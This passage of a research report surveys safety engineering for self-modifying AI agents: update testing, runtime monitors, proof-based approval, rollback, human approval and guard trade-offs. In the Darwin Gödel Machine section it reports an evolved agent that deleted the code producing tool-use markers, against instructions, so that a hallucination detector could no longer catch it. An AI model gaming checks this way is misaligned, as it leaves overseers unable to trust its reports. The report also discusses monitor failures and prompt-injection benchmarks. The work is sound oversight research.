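It's less clear how much selection contributed to the measured decline. Shao and colleagues found no harmful content in the data that one Absolute-Zero model had generated for itself. They then trained the original model directly on the correct solutions from that data, instead of rewarding it for its own successful attempts. The original model's safe rate was 70.5 percent, and it fell to 63.5 percent after Absolute-Zero training and to 52.25 percent after direct training on the solutions. The decline therefore didn't require harmful training examples. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to improve at tasks may be the main cause, but both methods trained the model to succeed at coding, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without that pressure.

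Developers can also select for safety, which weakens the premise. In the formal cycle in the survey by Chen and colleagues, the selection rule can require evidence of safety and permission as well as usefulness. But the requirement can cover only what the developer thought to include. The customer who received an unreasonable refund gave a high rating, so the feedback recorded the agent's mistake as a success.

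Chen and colleagues also point out that an agent's success in one case doesn't authorise it to adopt a general rule. Three payments made without problems are evidence that those three invoices were genuine, but the assistant still doesn't have permission to stop asking about later ones. The user who gave good feedback may not have meant to grant that permission.

### Updates that become unsafe together

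If old evidence doesn't cover a new version, the developer could test each update before adopting it. That would catch an update that is unsafe on its own, but two updates can each pass and still cause a violation together.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that gives everyone in an authorised group access to the listed bank accounts. One update to the prompt adds a person called Bob to the group, and one update to memory adds an account labelled BoA to the list, so together the updates give Bob access to BoA.

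| Configuration | Is Bob in the group? | Is BoA on the list? | Can Bob access BoA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00: neither update | No | No | No |
| 10: prompt update only | Yes | No | No |
| 01: memory update only | No | Yes | No |
| 11: both updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The payments assistant could have the same problem. Suppose one update adds the note that the plumber's invoices need no confirmation, and another adds a skill that copies the payee's account number from the latest invoice. With only the note, the assistant pays the account listed in the address book. With only the skill, the user can notice a changed account number before confirming the payment. With both, the assistant pays a forged invoice to account 999 without asking the user.

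To find out whether such failures occur in practice, Zhang and colleagues generated updates with published methods for improving an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. They didn't design any of the updates as attacks. They then paired updates to different components and ran the agent on the same request with neither update, each update alone, and both. A case was eligible only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and could still do the task with either update alone. An eligible case counted as a compositional failure if a violation appeared with both updates.

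They also tested sets of three updates. Each set requires eight configurations, and a failure counts only if the agent is safe in the other seven.

| Benchmark | Eligible pair cases | Failures | Eligible triple cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.01%) | 138 | 15 (10.87%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.18%) | Too few to analyse | |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.53%) | 578 | 3 (0.52%) |

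The researchers found 43 failures with two updates and 18 with three. Testing every update and every pair of updates would still have missed the 18.

These percentages don't estimate how often the problem occurs in deployed agents, and Zhang and colleagues don't present them that way. The Agent-SafetyBench rate comes from only 11 cases, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The AgentDojo sample is larger but less varied than it appears. It contains one tool update, one memory update and nine prompt updates, tested on 60 versions of a request to calculate a refund. Every pair includes the same tool, so that tool alone could account for many of the 22 failures. The study used only one model, Qwen3-32B.

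Randomness makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose an agent broke a rule in 1.5 percent of its runs by chance, whatever its configuration. About 1.5 percent of the cases that were safe in the first three configurations would then fail in the fourth and look like compositional failures. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by examining the tool calls and other records for evidence that the violation emerged only when both updates were active. Running each configuration many times would be a stronger safeguard. Still, a single genuine failure is enough to show that two individually acceptable updates aren't always acceptable together.

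### The number of combinations

A developer might respond by testing every combination, but the number grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues count the ways to choose one state from each of at least two components, where a state is one version of a component, such as a particular memory entry. With three components that have n₁, n₂ and n₃ states, the number of combinations is:

n₁n₂ + n₁n₃ + n₂n₃ + n₁n₂n₃

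If memory, prompts and tools have 10 states each, they form 300 pairs (3 × 10 × 10) and 1,000 triples (10 × 10 × 10), or 1,300 combinations. One new memory state adds 120 combinations, of which 10 are with a prompt, 10 are with a tool and 100 are with both. If each component grows to 20 states, the total rises to 9,200.

Testing each of the first 1,300 combinations on 200 batches of invoices would take 260,000 runs, and the new memory entry would add 24,000. The count of combinations also excludes those within one component, such as two memories that are harmless separately but misleading together. If any subset of the 30 states could be active at once, there would be more than a billion combinations.

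Testing the complete new version avoids this count, but the test tasks may not trigger the harmful combination. The no-confirmation note and the account-copying skill would together pass any set of tests without an invoice whose account number had changed.

### Checking combinations when they become active

Zhang and colleagues propose leaving most of this work until the agent runs. Their monitor keeps a hypergraph, a graph whose links, called hyperedges, can join more than two points. Each point is a state of a component, and each hyperedge joins states that might affect the same action. In the Bob example, one hyperedge would join the prompt update to the memory update.

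1. When the agent adopts an update, a program looks at the part of the hypergraph near the changed state and proposes new hyperedges that include it.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, removes the proposed hyperedges that seem implausible.
3. While the agent works, the monitor records which states are active in the current decision. A memory becomes active, for example, when the harness retrieves it into the prompt.
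4. When all the states in a hyperedge are active, a safety check examines the agent's next action before it takes effect and can block it.

The monitor checks the combination of Bob's membership and the BoA account only when a decision involves both, and it checks the action before Bob gains access.

The researchers tested the monitor on the same eligible pairs and compared it with three alternatives. SHE repeats safety and task tests on the whole harness after an update, HarnessLens tests only the changes that seem relevant to the agent's behaviour, and exhaustive checking applies the safety check to every proposed action.

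| Method | AgentDojo failures (of 157) | Agent-SafetyBench failures (of 11) | Agent Security Bench failures (of 1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Exhaustive checking | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hypergraph monitor's residual failure rate was 1.27 percent on AgentDojo, where it checked 33.6 percent of proposed actions; zero on Agent-SafetyBench, where it checked 20.1 percent; and 0.08 percent on Agent Security Bench, where it checked 24.6 percent. In the SHE results, retesting the whole agent after each update reduced the failures but still missed more than a quarter of them.

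The monitor's safety check used the same definition of a violation that the researchers used to count failures in each benchmark, an advantage that a real deployment might lack. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the monitor runs the check at the right moments. A company would have to supply its own check. If that check were a judge that missed 10 percent of violations, some would get through even when the monitor had identified the right combination.

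The researchers also tested different search distances for new hyperedges on the AgentDojo cases they used for the main result. Extending the distance from two steps to three reduced the remaining failures from four to two. Extending it to four prevented no more failures but raised the share of actions checked to 47.6 percent. The best distance could differ for another agent, and new cases would test the chosen setting more fairly.

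If a developer has a reliable check for every action, a fixed gate can apply it without any record of how the agent has changed. For example, a list of who may use each bank account would block Bob no matter which updates the agent had adopted. The hypergraph then only saves computation. That saving is negligible for a list lookup or the daily cap, but it could be substantial when the check is a language model that has to read a long trace.

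The monitor's guarantee also covers only recorded hyperedges. It detects when all the states in a recorded hyperedge become active together, but if the small language model has wrongly removed a hyperedge, its states can combine without triggering a check. Like the running totals for the daily cap, the hypergraph has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

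## Checking and reversing an agent's changes to itself

A developer who can't test every combination of updates can still control which ones the agent adopts. The strictest policy is to adopt an update only after proving it is an improvement. Weaker policies require testing the update, keeping a way to undo it, or asking a person to approve it.

### Adopting only what is proved

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest policy in 2003. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine makes a change once its proof searcher has proved that the change increases expected utility. The searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. It has to prove that making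 the change now is worth more than continuing to search, so the comparison accounts for better rewrites it might find later.

Such a proof shows that a change is beneficial according to the utility function, which may leave out safety. If the payments assistant's function counted only the invoices paid per hour, the machine might prove that dropping confirmations was an improvement. A developer could instead require a proof that the new version keeps a stated rule, such as the daily cap.

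Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible update, whether the updated agent will keep to the spending cap. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to decide whether any given program Q finishes. An agent that runs Q to the end and then pays the plumber $2,000 breaks the cap exactly when Q finishes, so checking the agent would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every Q.

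Despite the theorem, a developer can still refuse every update that comes without a proof. A simple program can check a finished proof line by line, and the harness can reject the update if no proof arrives within an hour. If the axioms are true and the proof checker is correct, this policy never accepts an update that breaks the rule. But it also rejects safe updates when nobody finds a proof in time.

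### The Löbian obstacle

Another problem arises when the new version will also make decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose the current assistant, A₁, is considering a successor, A₂. Both reason in the same formal system T, and A₂ will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.

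1. A₁ can't check A₂'s future actions individually, because the invoices that will prompt them haven't arrived. It knows only that A₂ will have a proof of safety for each action.
2. To approve A₂ on that basis, A₁ must prove in T that "if T proves an action safe, then it is safe" holds for every action.
3. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. In symbols, T ⊢ (□φ → φ) implies T ⊢ φ, where □φ means "T proves φ".
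4. Let φ be "this action is safe". If A₁ could prove the general statement in step 2, T would prove every action safe, including the unsafe ones. A₁ therefore can't prove it if T is reliable.

An agent A₁ that reasons in a formal system T can approve a successor A₂ that uses a weaker system whose reliability T can prove. But A₂ would then need a still weaker system for its own successor, and each generation could prove less than the one before. The obstacle may apply to a Gödel machine whose new version would keep searching for proofs. A₁ can still approve a successor simple enough to analyse directly, such as a fixed table of payees and limits.

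Later work has found partial solutions. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that some ways of giving an agent more trust in its successors let it postpone a task forever. Each version of the assistant could leave an invoice unpaid because it had proved that the next version would pay it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring certainty, and that comes to treat its own future estimates as reliable. The method is far too slow to run in practice and doesn't prove that any action is safe.

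A developer can avoid the obstacle for rules that a fixed gate enforces, such as the daily cap, because enforcing them doesn't require trusting the successor's reasoning.

### Verified programs under fixed contracts

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that a language model writes and improves. The user supplies a formal contract that every version must satisfy on all valid inputs, and a score that the system tries to raise. A planner model writes candidate agents in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the verifier can't prove within a time limit that a candidate satisfies the contract, the system rejects it.

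The planner wraps each language model call in a small program with its own contract, so the verifier doesn't need to analyse the model. Suppose the assistant asks a model how much to pay the plumber, who has already received s dollars today. The contract could require an amount v with v ≥ 0 and s + v ≤ 1,000. If the model's answer fails this check, the wrapper reports the error and asks again. In the configuration that Banerjee and colleagues tested, after five failures the wrapper runs a fallback that contains no model and that the verifier has already checked. In this example, the fallback could return zero.

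The wrapper's output therefore satisfies the contract whatever the model's weights are, so training the model doesn't invalidate the proof. In the self-training experiments described earlier, by contrast, training reduced the models' refusals of harmful requests. A badly trained model would still make the assistant less useful, because the wrapper would return zero more often.

The soundness theorem covers any agent that the system returns, but it assumes that the user's contract expresses the intended rule and that the axioms and contracts for the library functions are true. It also assumes that those functions always finish and have no side effects. A bank transfer has a side effect, so it would have to happen outside the verified functions or through a model of the bank that the developer trusts. Dafny's translator must also preserve the verified program's meaning when converting it to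 Python.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of task, including the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. They used a checker from Agent-C, the constrained agent described earlier, to determine whether each tool call followed the formalised policy. All the agents in this table used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Agent | Retail tasks completed | Retail violation rate | Airline tasks completed | Airline violation rate |
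|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Evolved without contracts | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

The airline tasks are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that contracts also help the search find better agents. The stated split leaves 38 of these tasks for testing, so SEVerA's advantage over evolution without contracts is about three tasks. The zero violation rates are expected from the theorem and apply only to the rules in the checker, so an agent with no violations can still fail nearly half its tasks.

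The experiment on mathematical word problems did include training, and accuracy rose from 53.2 to 66.0 percent with no violations of the required format. In a fourth task, finding formulas that fit noisy data, the system produced a verified program in 33 of 35 cases and returned nothing in the other two.

### Benchmark tests in place of proof

A contract can require an agent to respect a limit, but few developers could prove that a new tool will make the agent better at its job. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a test-running tool that helps one coding agent and confuses another. The system it describes therefore uses benchmark results instead of a proof.

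The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own Python code, but not the underlying language model. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

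Testing happens in stages to save money. On the software repair benchmark SWE-bench, each new agent attempts 10 tasks. Those that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and the best attempt 140 more. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0 percent and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

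The method included keeping agents that scored below their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have removed them. A developer can accept weaker agents in an isolated test environment, but doing so would be riskier for a working payments assistant, where every weak intermediate version could handle real invoices.

These scores measured coding ability, not safety, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated selection on an incomplete benchmark could amplify unwanted behaviour. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. However, another experiment produced an agent that passed a check without doing what the check was meant to test.

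The researchers wanted to stop the agent from inventing tool results. Its model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that all had passed, when it had called no tool. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text would show that it was imitating a tool call, so a detector looked for them there. One evolved agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

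The agent could not see the detector's code during this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more frequent when it could. Hiding the detector's code was not enough, because the agent could edit the code that produced the markers. A more robust check would use a log that the harness writes where the agent cannot edit it.

Some later systems leave less of the process fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it maintains its archive or chooses parents, but Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. To test each version, a developer would have to interrupt the task.

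### Small risks over many updates

Even a good test sometimes passes an unsafe update, and the risk grows with the number of updates. If each update independently has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe and accepted, the chance of at least one such update among n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 percent after 10 updates, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300.

The developer can limit the total by making the test stricter each time. Let δ be the largest acceptable chance of ever adopting an unsafe update, and give the i-th test an error allowance of

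δᵢ = δ / (i(i + 1))

Since 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), the first n allowances add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than δ. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the bound holds even if the errors are related. With δ = 5 percent, the agent could keep updating indefinitely with a total risk below 5 percent.

A smaller δᵢ requires more test data. Suppose an update counts as unsafe if the new version would break a rule in more than a share p of its tasks, and the developer accepts it only after n test tasks without a violation. An unsafe version passes with a probability below (1 − p)ⁿ, so n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δᵢ.

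| Update tested | Error allowance | Clean test tasks needed for p = 1% | Clean test tasks needed for p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 368 | 3,688 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 766 | 7,693 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 1,216 | 12,210 |

The error allowance for the hundredth update is about 5,000 times smaller than for the first, but the test is only 3.3 times longer. Testing 100 updates at p = 1 percent takes about 103,000 tasks, compared with 45,900 if the error allowance stays at 1 percent. Reducing p increases the number of tasks much more, since a tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many.

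Stricter tests also reject more good updates. A version that breaks a rule in one task in 2,000 is well within the 1 percent limit, but it would fail the first test 17 percent of the time and the hundredth 46 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the agent's real work and that the developer can recognise every violation. Each test needs new tasks, because an agent that has learned from earlier failures may have adapted to the old ones. The count i must include every candidate tested, not only those adopted, because if only the 50th version of an update passes, the assistant has had 50 chances to pass by luck.

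### Making updates reversible

If tests sometimes pass a bad update, the developer needs a way to remove it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent keep a change to its harness only if the agent can also supply a recovery program that restores the previous state.

A fixed instruction to reverse the change may not work. Suppose the assistant changes its confirmation limit from $500 to $900. "Set the limit to $500" would restore the wrong value in a copy of the assistant whose limit had been $300, and it would create a setting that never existed in a copy without one. The recovery program therefore needs a record of the old state. If m is the change, w records what is needed beforehand and u performs the recovery, the requirement for a starting state s is

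u(m(s), w(s)) ≃ s

where ≃ means that the two states are equivalent in everything the check covers. When the change opens a new resource, such as a network connection, the recovery program also receives a record of it. In the main experiment, the researchers tried each recovery program on 10 development states and 40 others. It had to succeed on all of the first group and on at least 19 of 20 in each half of the second.

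A language model attempted 600 tasks that required changes to a harness, and 478 of its changes worked. A test of capability alone would have accepted all 478, but 197 of them (41 percent) failed the recovery check.

Asking the model to repair its recovery programs rescued none of the 197 at first, mainly because the recovery language could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing but had no commands for restoring files, closing network connections or putting processing steps back in order. With those commands, the model rescued 180 in up to four attempts. It also received summary results from the 40 other states during repair, which may have helped. In a later test on 300 new tasks without this feedback, increasing the development states from 2 to 20 cut the rate of wrongly accepted recoveries from 16.8 percent to zero, but also reduced successful rescues from 49.7 to 35.0 percent.

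Restoring a saved copy of the affected state worked better than generating a recovery program, as EvoUndo does. When other changes had affected different parts of the harness, copies restored all 300 test cases and EvoUndo restored 243. When the changes had affected the same parts, copies restored 159 and EvoUndo 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where copies failed. Sah and colleagues intend it for cases where an exact copy is unavailable or insufficient, but they haven't shown that it works better there. For the assistant's notes and settings, a developer should probably start with ordinary backups.

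### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the harness doesn't reverse what the agent did in the meantime. If the no-confirmation note led the assistant to pay a forged invoice, deleting the note won't recover the $600. EvoUndo doesn't model outside services, and Sah and colleagues say that irreversible effects require compensation. The user might ask the bank to recall the payment, but the bank may refuse. An email to the wrong person is even harder to remedy, because a follow-up message can't erase what the recipient learned from it.

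A bad memory may also have produced other memories. After a month with the no-confirmation note, the assistant might have written a summary that describes the plumber as a trusted supplier, and a skill that pays trusted suppliers automatically. Deleting the original note leaves both in place. Restoring a complete backup from before the note would remove them, along with every useful update since, but it wouldn't remove a copy of the skill that the assistant had shared with another agent. If the old traces are still available, the assistant could also learn the same lesson from them again.

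To remove only the affected material, the harness would have to record which updates drew on which earlier ones. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair updates derived from a bad one, or on what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. They point out that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack. One successful attack shows that a bad memory can cause harm, but a recovery has to deal with every place where the memory or anything derived from it could become active, so blocking a single forged payment doesn't show that its cause is gone.

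### A trading agent with and without approval

People can also review updates, before or after adoption. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a stock-trading agent that revised its own strategies for seven and a half weeks while trading at live market prices with simulated money. Each night it reviewed the day and could propose changes to a strategy's rationale and trading rules. It could not change how much authority a strategy had or whether the system was monitoring it.

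Code checked every proposal. The strategy file had to be unchanged since the agent read it, the version number had to rise, and the protected fields had to stay the same. These checks prevent accidental overwriting and keep the agent from giving itself more authority, but they don't test whether a change is wise.

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator also had to approve the changes from the nightly review. All six proposed changes passed the code checks, but the operator vetoed two. In both cases, share prices had risen above the levels at which the agent planned to buy, so it proposed buying near the current price. One proposal would also have raised the limits on the size of the holding. The operator thought that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. The agent's argument was consistent and broke no rule, so only someone with a different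 view of the market would have rejected the changes. Zhang and Li don't report the account's returns, so it's unclear whether the vetoes were good decisions.

One of the approved changes fixed a mistake that the agent had found on its own. A strategy limited a holding to "less than 12", meaning 12 percent, but the system recorded holdings as fractions such as 0.2, so the limit could never take effect.

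Approval was slow, with a median wait of 8.8 hours and a maximum of more than three days over a weekend. For the next five weeks, the system applied nightly revisions automatically if they passed the code checks. It applied 56, usually within two minutes, and none failed the checks. The operator still approved changes made through a separate chat, and used that chat to remove 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own, a median of eight days after they were added. Human review therefore continued, but it took place after the new rules were in force. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy for another reason.

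The operator also found problems that had passed every check. All four live strategies had been marked as drafts for days, so the system wasn't monitoring them and their protective sell orders were inactive, even though every screen showed them as normal. The developer then added a "not monitored" label to the interface.

The two periods came one after the other in different market conditions, and the operator was also the paper's first author. An automatic safeguard that would have restored human approval after large losses never triggered. Zhang and Li therefore do not claim that either arrangement was safer.

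### Approving changes in advance

Approving the kinds of change an agent may make, instead of each change separately, would avoid most of the wait for approval. Regulators already do this for some software. The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess a high-risk system before they put it on the market and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

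Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not be high-risk.

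In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan can cover updates that software makes automatically. But the FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The device must also keep its intended use.

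Some self-evolving agents could fit these rules. A lender could state in advance that its credit-scoring agent will adjust its weights every month, list the data and accuracy tests, and keep the old version if the new one fails. AllPath's restriction to certain fields is similar, but a plan for it would also need limits on the new rules and a test of their quality. A fixed contract like SEVerA's could define what must stay true while the program and weights change.

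Open-ended evolution fits less well, because its purpose is to find changes that nobody specified. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't have listed the tools it would write. They could have described the test that each new agent had to pass, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept a selection procedure as a description of the changes. The FDA's preference for specific changes suggests that the FDA would not. A provider could more easily argue that the EU's wording allows it, but would still have to show how unknown changes would remain compliant. If the credit-scoring agent wrote a tool to collect applicants' social media posts, the original assessment would not cover the new data, even if the agent's accuracy had improved.

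## What monitoring costs in task performance

A check that blocks forged invoices can also block genuine ones, and every check takes time, computation or somebody's attention. Researchers often describe this as a trade-off between trust and utility, but they don't all measure the two in the same way.

### Defining trust and utility

Trust here means evidence that an agent running under its monitor has a low violation rate. Let V be the share of runs in which a violation takes effect. Developers can't observe V directly, so they estimate an upper limit from tests. If n independent test runs contain no violation, the 95 percent limit is the value of V that solves (1 − V)ⁿ = 0.05, roughly 3/n. Thirty clean runs support a limit of only about 10 percent, while 300 support about 1 percent. The extra 270 runs use more computation, but they increase trust without changing what the agent does, so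 they don't reduce utility.

Utility, U, is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. If the payments assistant pays the plumber's invoice but also sends $600 to account 999, the task doesn't count as a success. The utility lost by adding a monitor is U without the monitor minus U with it, measured on the same tasks. This loss is negative if the monitor helps the agent complete more tasks without breaking a rule.

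Monitoring also takes time, computation and human attention, which V and U don't measure. A gate that asks the user about every payment might keep V low and U high but take up the user's whole morning.

Ray uses a narrower measure, the false-block rate, which is the probability that a gate alters a proposed action that was permitted. The number of tasks lost to false blocks depends on how many calls a task needs and what the agent does after a block.

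### How false blocks add up

If a gate wrongly blocks a fraction f of permitted calls and its errors are independent, the chance that a run of n permitted calls has no false blocks is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Permitted calls in the run | Undisturbed runs, f = 1% | Undisturbed runs, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 81.9% |

The task length in the top row is close to that of a typical benchmark task. In *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the guard model checked an average of 4.22 calls per task when it was timed on AgentDojo. A guard that wrongly blocks 1 percent of calls would hardly affect the results of such a test, but it would disrupt most runs of a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

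An agent can still finish a run after a false block if it finds another permitted way forward. If it does so after a share r of false blocks, it finishes a run of n calls with probability (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ, where f is the chance that a call is falsely blocked, ignoring other causes of failure. The scripted planner in the medical evacuation study found an alternative after about four in five refusals. With r = 0.8 and f = 1 percent, 90.5 percent of 50-call runs would finish, compared with 60.5 percent if every false block ended the run.

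False blocks may also cluster. Suppose a judge wrongly blocks 20 percent of calls in the 5 percent of runs that involve foreign account numbers, and none elsewhere. The average is still 1 percent, and about 95 percent of runs have no false blocks. But a customer whose suppliers are all abroad would find the assistant almost unusable.

### Stopping the agent or explaining the problem

What happens after an alarm can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called TS-Guard to examine each tool call before it runs. They used it in one design where an alarm ended the task, and in another where the agent received the judge's verdict and explanation and could choose a different action. The table gives their AgentDojo results with prompt injections present.

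| Agent | Response to an alarm | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No check | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | Give the agent feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No check | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the task | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Give the agent feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback stopped nearly as many attacks as ending the task, and the agents completed many more tasks. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the design that ended tasks also used a separate filter on incoming text, which may have caused some of its lost tasks.

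GPT-4o scored 16 percentage points higher with the check than without it, probably mostly because it resisted the attacks. Without the check, injected instructions often diverted it from the user's task. Qwen2.5-14B followed injected instructions less often and gained almost nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that feedback would help an agent that isn't under attack.

More detailed feedback also improved results. In another benchmark of injected instructions, Qwen2.5-14B completed 58.1 percent of tasks when given the judge's full analysis and 52.5 percent when given only a safety rating. Attacks succeeded 7.0 percent of the time with the analysis and 26.0 percent with the rating. If the feedback only labels a payment unsafe, the agent may not detect that the instruction came from an email rather than from its user.

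Feedback from a guard model with many false alarms was less useful, since criticism of an action can't help much when the action was fine. Mou and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o test with two other guard models, and task completion fell to 24.9 and 22.4 percent, below the level without any check. The better of the two, ShieldAgent-THU, had caught 97 percent of unsafe calls in recorded AgentDojo runs but classified only 61 percent of all calls correctly.

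### False alarms that end the task

A robot benchmark shows the cost on harmless work more clearly. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. They gave it 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous instructions disguised with five attack methods. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions in the main experiment.

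The table shows six of the configurations they tested. The last column is a simple prediction that assumes every false alarm ends a task, and that alarms are equally likely on tasks the robot would have completed and tasks it would have failed.

| Guardrail | Dangerous outcomes under attack | Safe tasks with a false alarm | Safe tasks completed | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | | 64.8% | |
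| AgentSpec rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, plan text and image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, plan text and image | 31.2% | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, plan text only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, plan text only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

The prediction is within about 2.5 percentage points for every guardrail except RoboSafe. False alarms can therefore explain most of the lost work in these configurations, and there is little sign that the robot recovered from them. RoboSafe can prompt the robot to make a new plan, which may be why the robot completed twice as many tasks as predicted, though it still completed very few.

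Giving either Llama Guard or EMBGuard the camera image as well as the text reduced false alarms but let through more dangerous outcomes. The image usually shows an ordinary kitchen or living room, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this dilutes the warning signs in the text.

However, some guardrails were worse than others on both measures. EMBGuard with text and images allowed more dangerous outcomes than text-only Llama Guard, and the robot completed fewer safe tasks with it. AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, also did much worse than in its developers' own robot test, where it reduced completed hazards to zero. That test didn't include disguised instructions of this kind, and rules can only match the dangerous actions their author anticipated.

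### The same guard on different work

A guard can lower an agent's performance much more on some kinds of task than on others. Zheng and colleagues attached StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter judge, to an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested it on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard | Harmless work completed, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
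| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an average utility loss of 2.8 points. That figure averages a one-point gain on AgentDojo and a 6.6-point loss on AgentDyn, and leaves out AgentHarm, where the agent lost 18.1 points. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out openly harmful requests, and its harmless tasks may look similar enough that a judge mistakes them for harmful ones. ShieldAgent-THU reduced the harm score on AgentHarm further, to 1.3, but completion fell to 18.7 percent.

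A developer can learn little about a particular agent from an average over benchmarks. The AgentDojo result may be more relevant for an assistant that pays invoices from a fixed list of suppliers. An agent that helps a security team study malware probably does work closer to the tasks in AgentHarm, and the same guard could stop much of its legitimate work.

### Safety gains and lost work

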